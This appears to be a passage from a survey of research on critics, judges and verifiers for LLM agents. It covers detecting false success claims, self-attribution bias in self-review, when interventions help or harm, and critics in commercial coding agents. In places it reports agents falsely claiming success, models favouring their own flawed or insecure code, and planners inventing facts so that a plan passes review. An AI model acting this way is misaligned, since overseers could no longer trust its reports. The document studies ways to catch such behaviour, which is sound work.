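Unlike the judges, the classifier had labelled runs to learn from. Its labels also depended partly on the wording of the closing message, because a failed run counted as a false success only if the agent used phrases such as "successfully" and didn't admit a problem. That could have made the task easier, but a version that never saw the closing message did almost as well as one that saw only it. A bigger problem is that the classifier learns how agents in one setting talk. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.66–0.70.

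Two other comparisons in the study make the judges look worse than the evidence supports. In one, a reviewer checks the 10% of runs that a method ranks as most suspicious, and would find 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the reported precision implies that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge could place only 22% of them in the top 10%.

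In the other comparison, on AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.95. Every run in that test had failed, and the two groups differed only in whether the agent admitted it. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its work, so a perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored about 0.5. Therefore, only the τ²-bench result counts against model judges, and it comes from models that are now more than a year old.

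### Checking the result directly

A judge that can look in the database can check whether the agent issued a refund instead of relying on the agent's claim. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this access helps. They collected 516 runs in which agents searched the web, changed files and databases, or edited office documents. For the files, databases and documents, they replayed each run to recreate its final state. The same model then judged the runs with and without tools for inspecting the environment or searching the web.

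| Judge | Trace only | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. With tools, DeepSeek did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without them. Tools helped most where the trace represents the result poorly. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 45.1 to 76.3 on slide presentations, but only from 65.5 to 67.3 on databases.

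These scores are less impressive than they look, for the same reason that recall was misleading in the refund test. If half the runs are good, a judge that approves everything gets an F1 of 67. About half the file and database runs were good, so a score of 67.3 on databases is weak evidence that GPT-5 mini could tell good runs from bad, though the improvement on presentations is more convincing.

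A judge with tools also has to look in the right places. Allowing more rounds of tool use improved the verdicts, but more reasoning did not reliably improve them. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

Sometimes the agent already has the evidence that its claim is false. *RUIBench* reports that a fresh judge, given only the final images the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. These are recall figures, so interpreting them also requires the rate at which the judge flags successful episodes.

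*Task-State Governance* (2026) builds this separation into an agent that operates apps. A verifier that shares neither the agent's reasoning nor its prompts uses new screenshots to check that the requested change is visible and that nothing else in a list of protected fields has changed. It also requires evidence that the agent made the change, since otherwise an agent that did nothing could pass when the setting was already correct.

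*Goal-Autopilot* (2026) goes further and doesn't let the model decide whether a run is finished. A run counts as finished only after a program has checked a condition at every stage. The paper proves that such a system never reports a false success if the checks never pass when their condition is false, the model has no other way to declare success, and the checks cover everything the goal requires. As with LLM-Modulo's critics, a requirement that nobody has encoded goes unchecked.

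If a check is too strict, the system stops without finishing, so the mistake can't cause a false success. But such stops could be common, since the rule-based checks in Lù and colleagues' study rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful.

### Judging its own work

When one model is both planner and critic, its verdict can depend on how the plan reaches it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write code patches and rate how likely the patches were to be correct, then ran the software's tests to see which ones worked. They presented the same kind of rating task in three ways:

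| How the model rated its patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, with the patch supplied by the user | 0.99 |
| In the next turn of the conversation in which it wrote the patch | 0.92 |
| In the same response as the patch | 0.89 |

The model went from rating a working patch above a broken one in 99 of 100 random pairs (0.99) to doing so in 89 (0.89), because it raised its scores more for broken patches than for working ones. In one test with insecure code, models were five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as their own work.

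The bias appeared mainly when the model had really written the patch and the patch was still in the conversation as its own output, so the wording of the prompt can't fully explain it. When a model rated another model's patches in the same formats, with each patch inserted as if the rater had written it, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Explicitly telling a model that it had written a patch typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Allowing the model more reasoning before it answered did not consistently reduce the bias.

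This gives developers a reason to avoid the simplest kind of self-critique, in which the planner finishes a plan and the next message asks whether it is correct. That design is appealing because the model has already processed the conversation, so the follow-up question takes little extra compute. Madaan and colleagues and Bohnet and colleagues used a separate reviewing call instead, so their critics probably avoided most of this bias.

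A new conversation with the same model was enough to reach 0.99, so this bias alone is no reason to use a different model as critic. A different model may still help with mistakes that come from errors in the planner's knowledge. If the planner misinterprets a hotel's minimum-stay rule, a second copy may well misinterpret it too, just as repeated reviews by one model missed the same invented promises.

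Because of this bias, developers who test a critic on another model's plans may overestimate its performance. It may score 0.99 in the test but 0.92 when deployed to judge its own plans in a follow-up question. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and models no newer than GPT-5, so the size of the effect in long runs by current agents is unknown.

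## What does a wrong diagnosis cost, and when should a critic step in?

A critic can correctly identify a bad plan and still prompt the wrong fix. In the hotel example, the agent should respond to the $800 plan by searching again in case A, where the search missed the $190 hotel, and by revising the plan in case B, where the planner overlooked it. Confusing the two cases wastes some effort at best and, at worst, leads the agent to act on a made-up fact.

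### Revising when a fact is missing

If the critic treats case A as a planner error, the planner either keeps redrafting from the same two hotels until the loop reaches its limit or invents a $190 hotel that lets the plan pass. More reviews of the same options also helped little in ATLAS.

Catching an invented fact isn't enough to let an agent finish its task. *StateWise* (2026) tested agents that relied on a stored record containing an error. Deleting the record reduced unsafe actions but did little to help the agents finish, because they still lacked the correct fact. Replacing the record with verified information helped them finish.

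Futile revisions also delay the search or question that would have worked. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the cost of delay by removing a detail from a task and supplying it partway through the run. The detail was either the goal, meaning what the user wanted delivered, or an input, such as which data source to use. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was:

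| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Telling an agent the goal late barely helps, because almost every action depends on it. The researchers conclude that input details keep their value until about halfway, but agents that got them then scored 36%, barely better than the 33% for agents that never did. The groups were small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each type of detail, so differences of a few points mean little.

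These agents were acting while they waited. Delay does less harm in a loop that finishes the plan before the agent acts, as long as the agent doesn't execute the last rejected draft when the rounds run out.

### Searching when the planner made the mistake

If the critic treats case B as missing information, the agent searches for a hotel it has already found. The second search might fix the error if the $190 hotel turns up again and the planner picks it this time. Otherwise the error remains, and the planner has to find the same hotel in a longer list.

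Agents often search needlessly even without a critic prompting them to. *JET* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about software projects, and had them give an answer after every step. On many questions, the quality of the answers levelled off while the agents kept exploring. The number of tokens processed grows faster than the number of searches, because the model rereads the earlier results at each step. If each search adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes a total of 30,000 tokens of results over five searches and 110,000 over ten.

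Agents also ask users for information the users have already given. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, agents asked 609 questions. Of these, 53% were about a requirement the user had stated, 24% were about one the user had left out, and 23% were about no requirement at all. Some questions about stated requirements may have been reasonable requests for confirmation, but in many cases the agent seems to have overlooked the information and treated it as missing.

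A needless question can even add an error. In the same test, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others, although agents tended to ask more on harder tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

Even when a critic correctly diagnoses missing information, the agent must still choose whom or what to consult. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that retrieval cannot settle what a user meant, and that asking users for facts they may not know tries their patience.

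The closest thing to a direct measurement of a wrong diagnosis's effect comes from spoken dialogue. The system in *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) guesses why it misheard something, such as background noise, and asks the speaker to clarify. When it blamed the wrong cause, it still got about 60% of the improvement it got from a correct diagnosis, but it got none when it missed the error altogether. This result may not carry over to planning, because the dialogue system asked for clarification whichever cause it named, whereas a wrong diagnosis in planning can lead to an entirely different repair.

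### A rule for choosing the first repair

Here is a simple rule for deciding between a search and a revision. It is an illustration, not a method that anyone has tested on planners. Let m be the probability that information is missing, c_s the cost of a needless search and c_r the cost of a futile revision. The agent will have to make the right repair eventually, so only the wasted effort matters:

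```
expected waste if the agent searches first = (1 − m) × c_s
expected waste if the agent revises first  = m × c_r

search first when m × c_r > (1 − m) × c_s,
which means       m > c_s / (c_s + c_r)
```

Suppose a search costs 10 cents and a futile revision costs 30 cents, because the planner writes three more drafts before the loop stops. The agent should search first when m, the probability that information is missing, is above 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 25%. If m is 30%, searching first wastes 7 cents on average and revising first wastes 9 cents.

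If the agent can't search and has to ask the user, which costs 50 cents' worth of their time, the threshold rises to 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%. At m = 30%, the agent should now revise first. If the planner succeeds half the time when it has the facts, three more failed drafts raise m to 77%, and the agent should then ask.

The risk of an invented fact matters much more than the price of a few drafts. Suppose one futile revision in 20 produces a made-up hotel that passes review, and the agent then buys a nonrefundable $300 flight. This adds $15 to the average cost of a futile revision. The threshold for searching falls to 0.10 / 15.40, or about 0.6%, so the agent should search unless it is almost certain that it has the information it needs.

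The rule assumes that a search finds the missing fact and that a revision fixes a planner error. It doesn't cover infeasible tasks, where both are wasted effort. It also requires a reliable value for m, which current critics don't provide. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) likewise found that agents need well-calibrated probabilities to judge when more exploration is worthwhile.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more general rule, that an agent should ask a question if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden on the user. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this rule matched or beat hand-tuned thresholds.

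### When to stop searching and ask

A search that comes back empty makes the next one less promising. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out when an agent should give up and ask a person. Let h be the probability that the fact is in the records at all, and s the chance that one search finds it if it is. After k failed searches,

```
P(next search succeeds) = h × s × (1 − s)^k / (1 − h + h × (1 − s)^k)
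```

With h = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the chance starts at 30% and falls to 21%, 14%, 8% and 4% as the first four searches fail.

In their example, each search costs 0.1, each period of delay costs 1, and the person's time to answer costs 1. The person is available half the time. The best moment to ask then depends on the cost of interrupting them:

| Cost of the interruption | When to ask |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | Immediately |
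| 3 | After one failed search |
| 8 | After three failed searches |
| 60 | After six failed searches |

The agent should keep searching while it waits for a reply, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In this example, it should stop searching after five failed searches.

These figures apply to an agent with no other work. An agent with other work should sometimes ask sooner, because it can keep working while the person answers, but not while it searches. For example, an agent planning a trip could ask about the hotel budget and compare flights while it waits.

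The model assumes that the agent knows the probabilities and that every answer is correct. It also assumes that the agent has already correctly recognised that information is missing, so it helps only after the diagnosis.

### When stepping in does harm

The choice between searching and revising arises only after a critic objects. Some critics monitor an agent while it works and interrupt when they predict it will fail, but the interruption can cause an agent to fail at a task it would otherwise have completed.

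Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a condition for when this is worthwhile. Let p be the share of runs that fail without a critic, r the share of those that the critic rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. Then

```
change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive when  p × (r + d) > d
                        p > d / (r + d)
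```

This is the same arithmetic that explained why reviews could make good next-step decisions worse, except that p is now the failure rate.

A critic that rescues 30% of failing runs and spoils 20% of successful ones helps only if the agent fails more than 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 40% of the time. If the agent fails 20% of the time, the critic rescues 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of all runs and spoils 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, which lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points. If the agent fails 60% of the time, the same critic raises the success rate by 10 points.

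The critic was a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, trained to predict from a run so far whether it would fail. Its predictions were very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning. The critic could step in up to three times in a run of at most 15 steps.

They tested three agents on 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining several facts, 30 GAIA tasks for general assistants, and 202 household tasks in the text world ALFWorld. The ranges below cover both kinds of intervention, each with and without a correction to the critic's confidence:

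| Agent | HotPotQA: alone | HotPotQA: with critic | GAIA: alone | GAIA: with critic | ALFWorld: alone | ALFWorld: with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

The paper's headline result is a 26-point drop for MiniMax on HotPotQA. The largest drop in the table is 34.5 points, for the same agent on GAIA, though that result is based on only 30 tasks.

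The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. The researchers report gains of one to three points. They treat the largest, 2.8 points for Qwen, as a sign of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate.

### Why an accurate critic did so much damage

The damage on HotPotQA came from interrupting agents that already had the answer. When asked what year a variety show began, Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, 1974, but changed it to 2004 after three interventions and a long search. Repeated interruptions also used up MiniMax's steps, so the share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A higher step limit might have reduced the damage.

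Better timing didn't help much. In one comparison with Qwen on HotPotQA, the agent scored 57% alone, 51% with the trained critic and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate. Allowing interventions only after the fifth step gave 53%. Even if the critic had stepped in only on runs that were going to fail, the score would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, although that requires a perfect judge.

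The critic's standard message warned that the action might lead to failure and asked the agent to reconsider, but gave no diagnosis. These results therefore don't show what a critic could achieve by naming the $190 hotel. In the same study, more detailed feedback raised Qwen's score from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without a critic, but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. That feedback came from the agent's own model, which may not have identified the error. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a critic that gave specific feedback on tool calls wrongly blocked fewer than a third as many calls as one that gave generic feedback, and the agents succeeded more often.

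Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d on a pilot of at least 50 tasks before using a critic. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the failure-rate threshold for using a critic at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the critic could turn more than half of the successes into failures and still increase the total number of successes.

However, the estimate of d is very rough because there were few successes to spoil: at a success rate of 11%, 50 tasks yield only five or six per run. The formula is also true by definition for the runs that supply its numbers, so testing it requires checking whether those numbers hold for new tasks.

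The paper's measured success rates are a safer guide than its separate values of r and d. Its appendix lists 58 rescues and 13 spoiled runs for GLM, pooled across HotPotQA and GAIA. That would be a clear net gain, yet no version of the critic raised GLM's score on either benchmark.

### What raises the rescue rate

An agent may fail to use even a correct warning. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, restored 129 situations in which an agent had just made a mistake, such as changing the settings on the wrong phone line, and had 12 models take over. The share of mistakes they corrected depended on what the researchers told them:

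| Help given | All 12 models | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 21% |
| An earlier action was a mistake | 2% | 21% |
| Which action it was | 2% | 27% |
| What went wrong and how to repair it | 11% | 43% |

GPT-6.1-sol, the best model, ran on only 75 of the situations. For most models, knowing the faulty step made no difference, which limits the value of a critic that can only attribute failures. A repair plan helped, but the researchers had worked out the plans in advance and executed the fixes where they could find them. A critic would have to find the repair during the run.

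These rates include mistakes that no available action could undo and many that the researchers found no way to fix. A critic's job is easier when it reviews the plan before the agent acts, because the planner can still delete a bad step, such as a payment the agent might not be able to reverse later.

A high risk of failure does not by itself justify stepping in. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agent runs in ALFWorld to a given point, then compared continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. A high risk score therefore did not separate runs that help could save from runs that were already lost.

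The researchers therefore trained a controller on how each option had turned out, and tested it on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the expert. It handed over to the expert in 35% of runs, and the agent succeeded in 45%. A system that relied on predicted failure handed over in 48% of runs but succeeded in only 37%. The advantage was slight on two reasoning benchmarks. The agents were also older models with only seven or eight billion parameters, which left the expert a lot to improve.

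### Choosing the moment to help

*From Uncertainty to Action* measured the value of intervening at each step of an agent's run except the last. The researchers took 1,864 runs on app, household and shopping tasks and tried four interventions at each of these steps: a prompt to reflect, a critic, a stronger model's next action, and advice based on past failures. They let the agent finish after each intervention, producing about 82,000 continuations.

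On the app tasks, intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score with all four methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was up to 0.14 for Gemma 4 31B and up to 0.32 for Qwen3.6 35B. This drop is the d in Vasudev and colleagues' condition.

The best step to intervene at was often different from the one with the mistake. In runs that could be saved, intervening helped most around the middle, but the first step a judge marked as wrong tended to come in the last third. Intervening at a step judged wrong also helped less than intervening at one judged correct. Failure attribution may therefore be a poor guide to when a critic should intervene, even when it correctly identifies the mistaken step.

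The researchers trained a monitor to predict how much an intervention would gain at each step, and set its threshold to limit how many successful runs it disturbed. The monitor raised scores in all 12 combinations of task, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. Nearly half of the total gain came from the two combinations with Qwen on the household tasks. The other ten gained 4.9 points on average.

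Those gains came from the advice based on past failures, not from the critic. With a monitor trained for the critic, Gemma improved as follows:

| Tasks | Critic: going back after the run | Critic: during the run | Advice: going back after the run | Advice: during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps (AppWorld) | +2.2 points | +0.2 | +4.5 | +4.6 |
| Household (ALFWorld) | +5.6 | +2.7 | +10.7 | +8.1 |
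| Shopping (WebShop) | +5.1 | +4.2 | +5.5 | +5.8 |

The critic could inspect the live apps, but it barely improved results on the app tasks during the run. The study didn't test a critic without this access, so it can't show how much the access contributed.

Some of the improvement also came from trying again. On the household tasks, going back after the run and retrying with advice improved Gemma's results by 10.7 points, but this was only 5.0 points more than rerunning from the same step without a message.

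### Critics in commercial coding agents

In 2025, Google's coding agent Jules already had a critic that reviewed finished code in a single pass, according to *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) announced a second agent, which criticises and refines plans that no human has to approve before Jules writes any code. Google reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates, with a slightly longer planning phase.

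In its announcement, Google doesn't give the failure rate before the change or say whether 9.5% is a relative or an absolute reduction. If Jules had been failing 20% of the time, a relative reduction would lower that to 18.1% and an absolute one to 10.5%. Google also leaves out the number of tasks, how it compared the two versions, what counted as a failure and how often the critic spoiled a good plan.

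The announcement also doesn't describe what the critic does when information is missing. In a separate mode introduced earlier (Google, 2025), Jules asks clarifying questions and refines the plan with the user. That conversation doesn't happen when a plan is approved automatically, so a critic that found a gap would have to search for the missing information, stop the task or let the planner guess.

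GitHub's (2026) command-line coding agent can call a critic named Rubber Duck to review a plan, a design, code or tests. An earlier experimental version used a critic from a different model family to avoid shared blind spots. The agent could call the critic after drafting a plan or writing complex code, before running new tests, or when it got stuck. GitHub expected the biggest benefit after planning, before later work could build on a bad decision.

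GitHub reports that on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. It doesn't give the size of that gap. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. GitHub also doesn't report how GPT-5.4 did by itself, so some of the gain may come from adding another capable model rather than from criticism.
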